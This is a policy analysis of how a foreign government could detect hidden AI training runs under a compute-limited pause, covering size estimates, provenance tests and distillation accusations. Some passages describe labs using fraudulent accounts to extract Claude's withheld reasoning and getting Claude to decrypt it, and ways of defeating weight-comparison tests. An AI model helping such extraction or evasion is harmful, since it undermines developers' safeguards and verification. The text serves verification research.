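The highest estimate is nearly 100 times the lowest, and limits of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP both fall between them. K2's capability isn't enough to rule out the lowest figure, because judging how much training a model that good needed means assuming a certain algorithmic efficiency, which is what's in dispute.

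Open weights are still very useful to an investigator because they show the model's exact size and let foreign governments test the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot interfere.

### Speed, price and substitution

When a developer offers a model only through an interface, outsiders can estimate its size from how fast it answers. To produce a token for a single user, the chips must read all the active parameters from memory. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If each parameter takes up one byte and the model produces 100 tokens per second on such a machine, it can have at most about 270 billion active parameters.

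This bound is loose because outsiders usually don't know how many chips are serving them, and because many providers use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, the bound triples to about 800 billion. A slow answer is weak evidence that a model is large, because the provider may be serving many customers at once.

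Price is an even rougher guide to a model's size. R1 cost about 1/27 as much per output token as o1, but customers could not tell how much of the difference came from the models' sizes and how much from OpenAI's profit margin. In late 2024 Epoch AI used speed and price together to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Any error in the size estimate carries over directly into the estimate of training compute, adding to the much larger uncertainty about the number of training tokens.

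The model behind an interface may not be the one the developer advertises. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over one ten-day period. It also alleges that DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected customers who used its models through certain programming tools.

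If that is right, a foreign evaluator who tested a Chinese model through its website could have been testing an American one. Under a pause, the evaluator might then accuse the developer of a hidden training run because of capabilities that came from another company's model. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem, but it would miss any stronger model that the developer offers only online.

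### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Testers can look for it by switching off web search and asking about election results and other events from successive months until the answers become unreliable. With open weights, they can also measure how well the model predicts text from each month, which is a more sensitive test. If a model knows a lot about events after a pause began, its developer must have done some training after that date.

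Testing what a model knows about events gives only a rough date for its training cutoff. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a model usually knows less about the last few months before its cutoff than about earlier ones. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues found that models' effective cutoffs often differed from the dates their developers stated, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text.

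A model's knowledge cutoff does not establish when its main training run took place. A developer could take a model from before the pause and teach it recent facts in a short additional run, which might use a tiny part of the permitted compute. It could also do a large, forbidden training run on old text alone, which would leave the model with an early cutoff. Cutoffs are most useful for checking a specific claim, such as a developer's claim that it finished all training before the pause. A model that can describe the following year's news in detail would refute that claim.

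### Technical reports

A good technical report supplies the missing details, namely the number of training tokens, the type of chip and the hours of chip use, but they all come from the party under suspicion. As with DeepSeek-V3, outsiders can check whether the figures are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true.

Developers often publish less than DeepSeek did. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it disclosed the total of 2.8 trillion parameters but not the number of active parameters, the training data or the training methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. If K3 used the same share of its parameters for each token as K2, it would have about 90 billion active parameters. Training it would then take 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 15.5 trillion tokens, a little below a limit of 10^25, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on 20 trillion tokens, a little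 above the limit. Moonshot also described K3's design as sparser than K2's, which suggests a smaller active share and therefore less compute.

Moonshot soon released the weights and a technical report, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes. The company says that better architecture, data and training recipes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, K2. K2 was about a year old, so the claimed gain is close to the long-run average of 2.8-fold a year and well below the highest estimates. The claim is a selling point today, but under a pause Moonshot would have a reason to exaggerate it because it would be part of the company's legal defence.

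### Ways to inherit another model's training

A developer can gain a lot of capability from someone else's earlier computation, most famously through distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT preserved 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. An analyst who assumed that the student had learned in the same way as the teacher would have overestimated its training compute about thirtyfold.

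Epoch AI points out that distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run the teacher to produce training data, and to train the student. Existing rules typically count only the compute used to train the student. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the Biden administration's executive order, since revoked, did not. For phi-4, a small model trained partly on text by GPT-4o, generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

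Negotiators would have good reasons not to count the teacher's training. The teacher may belong to another company, which may have trained it lawfully before the agreement. One teacher can also have thousands of students, and counting its full training compute for each of them would outlaw even tiny models. But the choice greatly changes a student's total. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^24 FLOP to train a student of Grok 3, which itself took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, the student's total is a tenth of the limit without the teacher's training and about 46 times the limit with it.

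Stealing a model's weights requires no training. The thief gets the full capability at once and can then fine-tune the model to look like a new product. Although this would be a serious crime, it might not breach an agreement that limits only training compute.

A developer can also continue training an older model, whether its own or one with open weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to stay under a compute threshold, which includes fine-tuning an existing model, reusing its components and expanding it into a larger one. The gains can be large. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%, although the additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer.

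Evidence of copying weakens the case for a hidden training run. If American officials show that a Chinese laboratory distilled an American model, training its own model on the American model's outputs, they also offer a possible explanation for its progress that requires little compute. The laboratory would face an awkward choice between admitting to the copying and leaving its progress unexplained. However, a laboratory that broke the pause could have both copied a model and conducted a hidden training run, and distillation alone would not explain a model that clearly surpassed every model it could have learned from.

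### Tests of common origin

Investigators who suspect theft or further training can compare the two models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test uses the fact that the order of the units in a network layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's behavior. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have their units in unrelated orders.

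Zhu and colleagues test whether two models share an origin by comparing their weights. They measure how closely the weights match in their actual order, then shuffle one model's units many times and measure again. If the actual order matches better than almost all the shuffled ones, the models very probably share an origin. The shuffling gives the test a known rate of false alarms, whatever data the developers used. Among all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every pair with a common origin, and it still worked after long fine-tuning.

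A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test, which pairs up units by how they respond to the same inputs. It still works after such changes and on models with different architectures, but it has no exact false-alarm rate.

Both tests require the weights of both models. The owner of a closed American model could compare it in private with a Chinese open-weight model, but China would have to trust the owner's report of the result. Proving that two models share an origin also doesn't show how much training came afterwards. A laboratory could start from a stolen or lawful older model and then add 10^26 FLOP of forbidden training.

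Investigators who can only query a model have to compare its answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena measured how often two models produce the same output and compared the result with the agreement between unrelated models. On more than 600 small models, their test was right 90% to 95% of the time when it reported that one model was derived from another, and it found 80% to 90% of the real derivations. Up to a tenth of its positive results were wrong, which might be acceptable for enforcing a software licence but is a poor basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

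*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, a 2025 paper by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, describes a stricter test for developers who kept records of their own training. Models retain text seen late in training slightly better than text seen early. If a suspect's model also retains the accuser's training data better the later it appeared in the accuser's random ordering, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. In tests on more than 40 models derived from two open families, the probability of a chance match was at most about one in 100 million for all but six.

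Distillation is much harder to prove from the finished model. A student model can start from its own random weights, so a weight comparison would correctly show that its weights were not derived from the teacher's. Investigators must rely on traces in the model's output, such as rare errors or phrases it shares with the suspected teacher.

Shared errors are common among models with no known connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. To show that one model was trained on another's outputs, an investigator would need errors that unconnected models share much less often, and a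 comparison with models that were certainly not trained on those outputs.

Phrasing has similar problems. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan trained classifiers to recognise which family of models had written a text. The classifiers attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI's models. Their false-positive rate was only 0.04% on the families used in training, but these did not include R1, so that rate does not carry over to it. A resemblance in style also does not show whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models on purpose or picked up their text from the web.

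### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used a weight comparison to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Huawei had just released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which has 72 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active. HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had used "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model several times to make a larger one that uses only some of its parts for each token, and then continues training.

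HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights in each layer were spread around their average, giving each model a profile across its layers. The profiles of Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group argued that such profiles persist through long periods of further training and so identify which earlier model a model was built from.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge within days. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. It did not say which models that code came from. A GitHub user defending Pangu applied HonestAGI's method to other pairs of models and reported a correlation of 0.87 between a Baichuan model and an older Qwen model, which come from different companies. If unrelated models can reach 0.87, Pangu's 0.927 is much weaker evidence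 of copying than it seems.

HonestAGI's method had no known false-alarm rate. It compares only a few dozen numbers per model, and developers who use similar designs and settings may get similar profiles without copying. The shuffling test avoids this weakness by calculating how often a match would arise by chance. Soon after HonestAGI's analysis, an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu alleged that colleagues had passed off rivals' models as their own. Such an account could be stronger evidence than the correlation, but only if investigators could identify and question the writer.

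Under a pause, HonestAGI's accusation that Huawei derived Pangu from Qwen would have helped Huawei. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. If Huawei had started from Qwen, it might have needed far less new computation and stayed within the limit. Huawei would then have had a reason to admit to copying, while its accusers would have had a reason to argue that Pangu was original.

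### The distillation accusations of 2026

American developers made far larger claims of copying in 2026, based on a different kind of evidence. In February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its defences. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

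Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could not have relied on tests of the finished model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

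The accusations grew during the year. In a June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare. In September, Anthropic's report on misuse accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
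| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of buying recorded conversations from resellers, and MiniMax, which it accused of setting up a reselling service through a shell company. Much of the copying targeted Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. Anthropic normally withholds the raw text and returns an encrypted reference to it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into readable text.

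OpenAI reported the same trick in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30. It had first seen the activity in early July. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 and OpenAI had shut the operation down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it cited no technical evidence and declined to give more detail for security reasons.

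The US government made similar accusations. A White House memo in April described coordinated campaigns run through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

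Few of the accused companies answered in detail. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and Alibaba did not reply to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, who said that distillation was widely used and that the accusation was an attempt to hold China back. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime. By then China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

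Account records show when someone collected the material and how much, and a developer cannot remove them by altering its finished model. But the accusers hold the records and have published only summaries, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Several companies may also use the same reseller, which makes misattribution more likely. Anthropic, for example, found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba. And a laboratory that distils an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no records with anyone else.

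The largest gap in the evidence is whether collecting Claude's answers improved Alibaba's models. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models, but does not report testing how much they improved as a result. It cites its own research as showing that fewer exchanges than Alibaba collected can bring significant gains. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that copying helped. In February, it argued that people wrongly took Chinese progress as proof that export controls had failed, when much of that progress depended on copying. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called for stricter controls and added that effective distillation still requires a minimum amount of compute.

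### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to connect such records to a particular model. According to CyberScoop, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable model, but gave no details of how the government knew. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

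The evidence that American companies published later only partly fits the claim. According to Anthropic's September report, most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and the only attempt on Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu. OpenAI's figures point to a campaign that peaked in late July, after Moonshot had announced K3. That campaign can hardly explain K3's abilities, though it might have contributed to a later model.

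Others tried to judge from K3's own performance. The Decoder suggested that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics, compared with its strong scores on popular benchmarks, might indicate distillation. But Anthropic maintains that training on copied reasoning improves a model in many fields, including ones the copier did not target. If so, uneven results are poor evidence of distillation, and tuning to popular benchmarks would explain them just as well. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation but far from all of it. An unofficial early estimate put K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so there was no jump that would suggest a hidden training run or a sudden increase in copying.

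In the summer of 2026, CAISI placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, rivalled its own Mythos model in hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Under a pause, a jump like that would have raised suspicions of a hidden training run.

Anthropic's records suggest another cause. Before the release, Zhipu's researchers had turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises, collected solutions from the best model of another, unnamed American company, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade them. Training on that material might take very little compute. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, involved 151 million exchanges. If each contained 5,000 useful tokens, training a model with K2's 32 billion active parameters once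 on all those tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 14% of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. In a dispute over GLM-5.3, the American companies that accused Z.ai of theft might therefore hold the best evidence that it did not conduct a hidden training run.

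## Unreleased models, public demonstrations and silence

Investigators need some access to a model to compare its weights, time its answers or look for its knowledge cutoff. But a rival can publish what a model has produced without releasing the model, which leaves foreign analysts with only the result and the developer's account of how the model reached it. Two American developers published mathematical results from unreleased models in late 2026.

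### Proofs without the model

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 families of results, by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without one might contain errors.

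On December 2, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which concerns Hilbert spaces, an extension of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the trivial cases of zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three independent checking programs, which all accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem rather than an easier version.

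The mathematics is therefore right, but the file would have passed the same checks whether the model had taken 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train, and even if a person had written every line.

Everything else that outsiders know about these results comes from the developers. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, lists what mathematicians would like developers to disclose, including the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time and cost of each result, and the number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve. The list does not include the size or date of the training run, which mathematicians have little reason to care about. A developer could therefore follow every recommendation without giving a treaty inspector anything to check.

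The inference compute used to find a published proof varies enormously. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per result, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A month later, the model behind the October manuscripts solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about whether smooth fluid motion can break down. The solution took roughly 10,000 agents and "millions of dollars" of computing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The cost per result differed by a factor of about 10,000 or more, which readers could not have worked out from the proofs.

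Even the Navier–Stokes effort used little compute compared with a training run. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it has 100 billion active parameters, writing those tokens took about 2 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^11 = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 3% of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 for a single training run, although the agents also had to read each other's messages, which could multiply the total several times. A developer that kept to a strict limit on training could easily run such an effort, and foreign analysts might think the result came from a much larger training run.

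Outsiders also have to rely on developers' accounts of how much people helped. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the invariant subspace proof and improved its presentation. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude made progress in August on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude doubted its finding at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". Anthropic published detailed transcripts of that work, so readers can judge how much the prompts contributed.

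Analysts also cannot easily place a single proof on a scale of capability. The method of Ho and colleagues needs scores from many models on the same tasks, but a solved problem is one success by one model, and the only guide to its difficulty is how long people had failed to solve it. OpenAI's 4,000 problems could have served as a benchmark if other models had attempted the same list, but many of the solutions are now public, so later models may have had access to them.

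### Dating the training run

If a rival presents a remarkable result, such as a proof, four months into a pause, it may have trained the model before the agreement began, when there was no limit. The proof does not show when the model was trained, and outsiders cannot date an unreleased model by asking it about recent events.

OpenAI did disclose when it began training its mathematics model. According to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, training began on August 28, and OpenAI set the model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem and others on September 1. The agents had their proof on September 5. Training was still under way, as noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* notes, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version during the effort, according to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

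The date is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI did not say whether the training that began on August 28 started from random numbers or from an existing model. If it started from random numbers, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at the speed of DeepSeek's chips could have done about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the four days to September 1. If it started from an existing model, most of the computation may have been months older. If a pause with a limit of 10^25 FLOP had begun in mid-August, OpenAI would have broken it in the first case, but in the second it might have lawfully added a little training to an old model.

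Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, learned little when asking OpenAI for details. Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with a colleague at Anthropic, partly using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and for some time got no direct answer. OpenAI also did not answer a question about whether the model had trained on the pair's sessions, according to the statement that Willison quotes. It wrote that it could not rule out that data derived from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. If a developer is unsure what went into its own model, even honest answers to a treaty partner may be incomplete.

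In 2026, several developers had models for weeks or months before the public could use them. OpenAI showed its ten August results about five weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in early September. The mathematics model was still unreleased on October 6, which was 39 days after OpenAI said training began. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave it to more than 50 partner organisations to find flaws in important software, according to *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

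These are minimum delays, because developers rarely say when they finished training a model. A pause might well come with rules that lengthen the delays. Amodei's proposals for legislation, which Lifland quotes, would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block their release.

A reasonable allowance would be about six months. Astra took five weeks from demonstration to release, and OpenAI must have done much of the training before the demonstration. The rest of the allowance covers testing and the slower releases expected under a pause. During those six months, a strong new model would be almost no evidence of a breach. Afterwards, it would become less believable each month that a new model had been finished before the pause, because a developer that holds back a finished model loses sales while its competitors catch up. It would always remain possible, though,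 because a developer that saw a pause coming would have had good reason to finish as many models as it could beforehand and release them one by one.

The catch-up formula makes a strong model look most suspicious in the first months of a pause, which is exactly when its developer is most likely to have trained it beforehand. For a 50-fold gap, lawful developers would match the old frontier after about 43, 20 or 14 months, depending on whether efficiency grew threefold, tenfold or thirtyfold a year. A rival's model of that quality would be hard to explain innocently only after old training had stopped being a good explanation and before better methods had become one. The table shows how long that period would last:

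| Old training is a good explanation for | Threefold yearly gain | Tenfold yearly gain | Thirtyfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 31 months | 8 months | 2 months |

If efficiency grows quickly and developers hold models back for a year, there is almost no time during the pause when a newly released model would be strong evidence of cheating. The parties could lengthen that time by listing their unreleased models, with test scores, on the day the pause begins.

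### Whether a cheater would release its best model

A government that had secretly broken a pause would want to benefit from a stronger model without being accused. It could keep the model secret, use it for AI research or intelligence work, and let its laboratories release a weaker one. A laboratory that had kept the rules would have less reason to hide its best work. A rival's release of a strong model is therefore some evidence that it complied, which partly offsets the suspicion that the model's abilities arouse. The evidence is stronger if the rival also publishes the weights and the training method, because accusers can then count the parameters and try the method themselves.

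Releasing a model is strong evidence of compliance only if doing so would be risky for a cheater. DeepSeek published R1's weights and method, but the weights could not have revealed which chips it used, so publishing them would have carried little risk even if DeepSeek had trained on smuggled H100s. Similarly, if foreign analysts cannot tell a hidden training run from an efficient lawful one during a pause, a cheater has little to fear from releasing its model, and the release is only weak evidence of compliance.

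A cheater might also have strong reasons to release the model, most obviously revenue, since a large training run is expensive and developers usually recover the cost through sales. Revenue matters less if a government pays for the run. A developer could also sell access quietly to a few trusted customers, much as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners.

Prestige may be harder to resist. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that includes Navier–Stokes. A week later it announced its own proof on a call with reporters before outsiders had seen it, as Stan reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026). OpenAI thereby revealed that it had a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the model it had just put on sale. OpenAI was free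 to train the more capable model, but a laboratory that had trained one illegally would feel the same pressure from a competitor's success, and its researchers would want credit for their discoveries.

A government may want its rivals to know that it is ahead, for example before talks on renewing or tightening a pause, because a secret model gives it no bargaining power. It would probably prefer to demonstrate the model rather than release it, so that it could show what the model can do and stay vague about when the laboratory trained it.

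The selection argument is weakest when a company breaks the limit without telling its government. The company may have miscounted its training compute or believe it has found a loophole, in which case it would release the model as usual. The release might help expose a real violation, but foreign officials would be wrong to conclude that the other government had deceived them.

A careful cheater could also release a model trained to imitate its hidden one. Training the released model might take only a permitted amount of compute, so its published size and token count would be within the limits, and its unusual quality would look like good engineering. Outsiders might become suspicious if they followed the published method and got a worse model.

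The selection argument hardly applies to a demonstration without a released model. A published proof brings a laboratory much of the prestige of a release and gives investigators very little to examine, so even a cautious cheater could publish one at little risk.

### Bluffs and exaggerated claims

A demonstration may also suggest a model that does not exist. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved ten open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had only found solutions that were already published, and the executive deleted the post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. During a pause, a rival government might have spent those days preparing an accusation. Seven months later, another OpenAI model found a counterexample to a question that Erdős had posed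 in 1946, and Bloom put his name to a paper verifying it. Analysts who dismissed the second claim because the first was false would have been wrong.

A Lean proof rules out mathematical errors, but a developer can still exaggerate its model's role by crediting it with human work or by publishing the successes without mentioning the failures. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not given the number of failed attempts behind its ten August results. OpenAI did give the number of problems for the October manuscripts, which was 4,000. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. Rivals who saw only ten published proofs could not tell whether the model had solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of 4,000, which would suggest very different levels of capability.

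Boasting is riskier during a pause, because an impressive result invites an accusation. But a company running out of money may worry more about its investors than about foreign inspectors, and a government may want to look stronger than it is before negotiations. The other side might respond by leaving the agreement or starting its own forbidden training run to catch up with a model that doesn't exist.

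One way to expose a bluff is to ask the developer to repeat the performance on new problems under supervision. First Proof, a mathematics challenge from early 2026, used ten research problems whose answers nobody had published, so a model could not look them up. But OpenAI's first attempt was a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company first thought one of the model's proofs was probably correct and later concluded that it was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the test and have experts check the answers. A developer that refused might be bluffing, but might also be protecting trade secrets.

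### When a rival shows nothing

A quiet rival may still be breaking the rules. The public learned of OpenAI's mathematics model eleven days after training began, because OpenAI chose to announce it. If the company had not heard a rumour about the Millennium Prize problems, it might have kept the model to itself for months. A government that judged OpenAI by its products during that time would have underestimated it.

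A hidden model can also give its owner a lead, for example by speeding up AI research or finding flaws in a rival's software. A laboratory's releases give only a lower bound on what it has built, and tests of even a released model can miss capabilities that the developer wants to hide.

Silence is informative when news would have been expected. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb in secret. AI developers normally publicize their work. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22. If a company with that record suddenly stopped releasing models, foreign analysts would have good reason to look more closely.

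During a pause, many laboratories that obey it would also go quiet. They would have fewer new models to release, and might hold back their best results for fear of being accused of a violation. Analysts would have to consider the silence alongside other evidence, such as electricity use. If a laboratory publishes nothing while its data centres draw as much power as before the pause, it may be serving more customers with its old models or training a new one.

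## How much weight a new model should carry as evidence of a breach

A surprisingly strong model makes a hidden training run more likely, but officials who must decide on a response need to know how much more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the answer if analysts can supply three numbers. They need the prior, which is the probability they gave to a hidden run before they saw the model. They also need the chance that such a model would appear if the rival had cheated, and the chance that it would appear if the rival had complied. Dividing the chance under cheating by the chance under compliance gives the likelihood ratio, and

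odds after seeing the model = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A 5% chance of a hidden run means odds of 1 to 19.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a foreign laboratory has carried out a hidden training run, and the laboratory then releases a model far better than its last one. They believe that a laboratory with a hidden run would make such a jump half the time, and that a laboratory within the limit would make it one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the odds of a hidden run rise from 1:19 to 5:19. The probability rises from 5% to 5/24, or about 21%, so the laboratory has still probably complied.

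Out of 1,000 laboratories in this position, 50 would cheat, and 25 of those would release a surprisingly capable model. Of the 950 that complied, 95 would also release one. Officials who accused all 120 laboratories would be wrong 95 times.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions (prior 5%, jump 50% likely after a hidden run) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hidden run |
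|---|---|---|
| Jump 10% likely under compliance | 5 | 21% |
| Jump 40% likely under compliance | 1.25 | 6% |
| Jump 10% likely under compliance, but cheaters release a quarter as often | 1.25 | 6% |
| Jump 40% likely under compliance, and cheaters release a quarter as often | 0.31 | 1.6% |

The release rate matters because a cheater may prefer to keep its best model secret. In the last row, a strong public model is evidence of compliance, so analysts should trust the laboratory more after seeing it.

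The chance that a developer complying with the pause would make such a jump is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on how quickly a compliant developer can catch up, and published estimates of that differ widely. Analysts who find 10% and 40% equally plausible should use the average, 25%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and a probability of a breach of about 10%.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a joint technical body test models from declared training runs to learn what developers can achieve with the permitted compute. The tests are meant to show when the limits need tightening, but they would also record how often lawful developers make large jumps in capability. That record could help in judging how strongly a rival's new model suggests a breach.

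### What should set the prior

A likelihood ratio of 5 raises a 1% prior probability of a hidden run to about 5%, and a 20% prior to about 56%. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on every technical question about a model and still disagree about whether its developer had probably cheated. A joint panel could avoid that dispute by reporting only the likelihood ratio, as forensic scientists often do in court, and leaving each government to apply its own prior.

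The prior probability of a breach should reflect only what analysts knew before the model appeared. If an official grows more suspicious of a country because of a new model, and then uses that suspicion as the prior for judging the same model, they count the evidence twice.

The prior also depends on whether it covers a whole country or a single laboratory. If there is a 5% chance that one of a country's ten leading laboratories is cheating, and no reason to suspect any one more than the others, each has a prior of 0.5%. A likelihood ratio of 5 then raises the probability for the laboratory with the surprising model to only about 2.5%.

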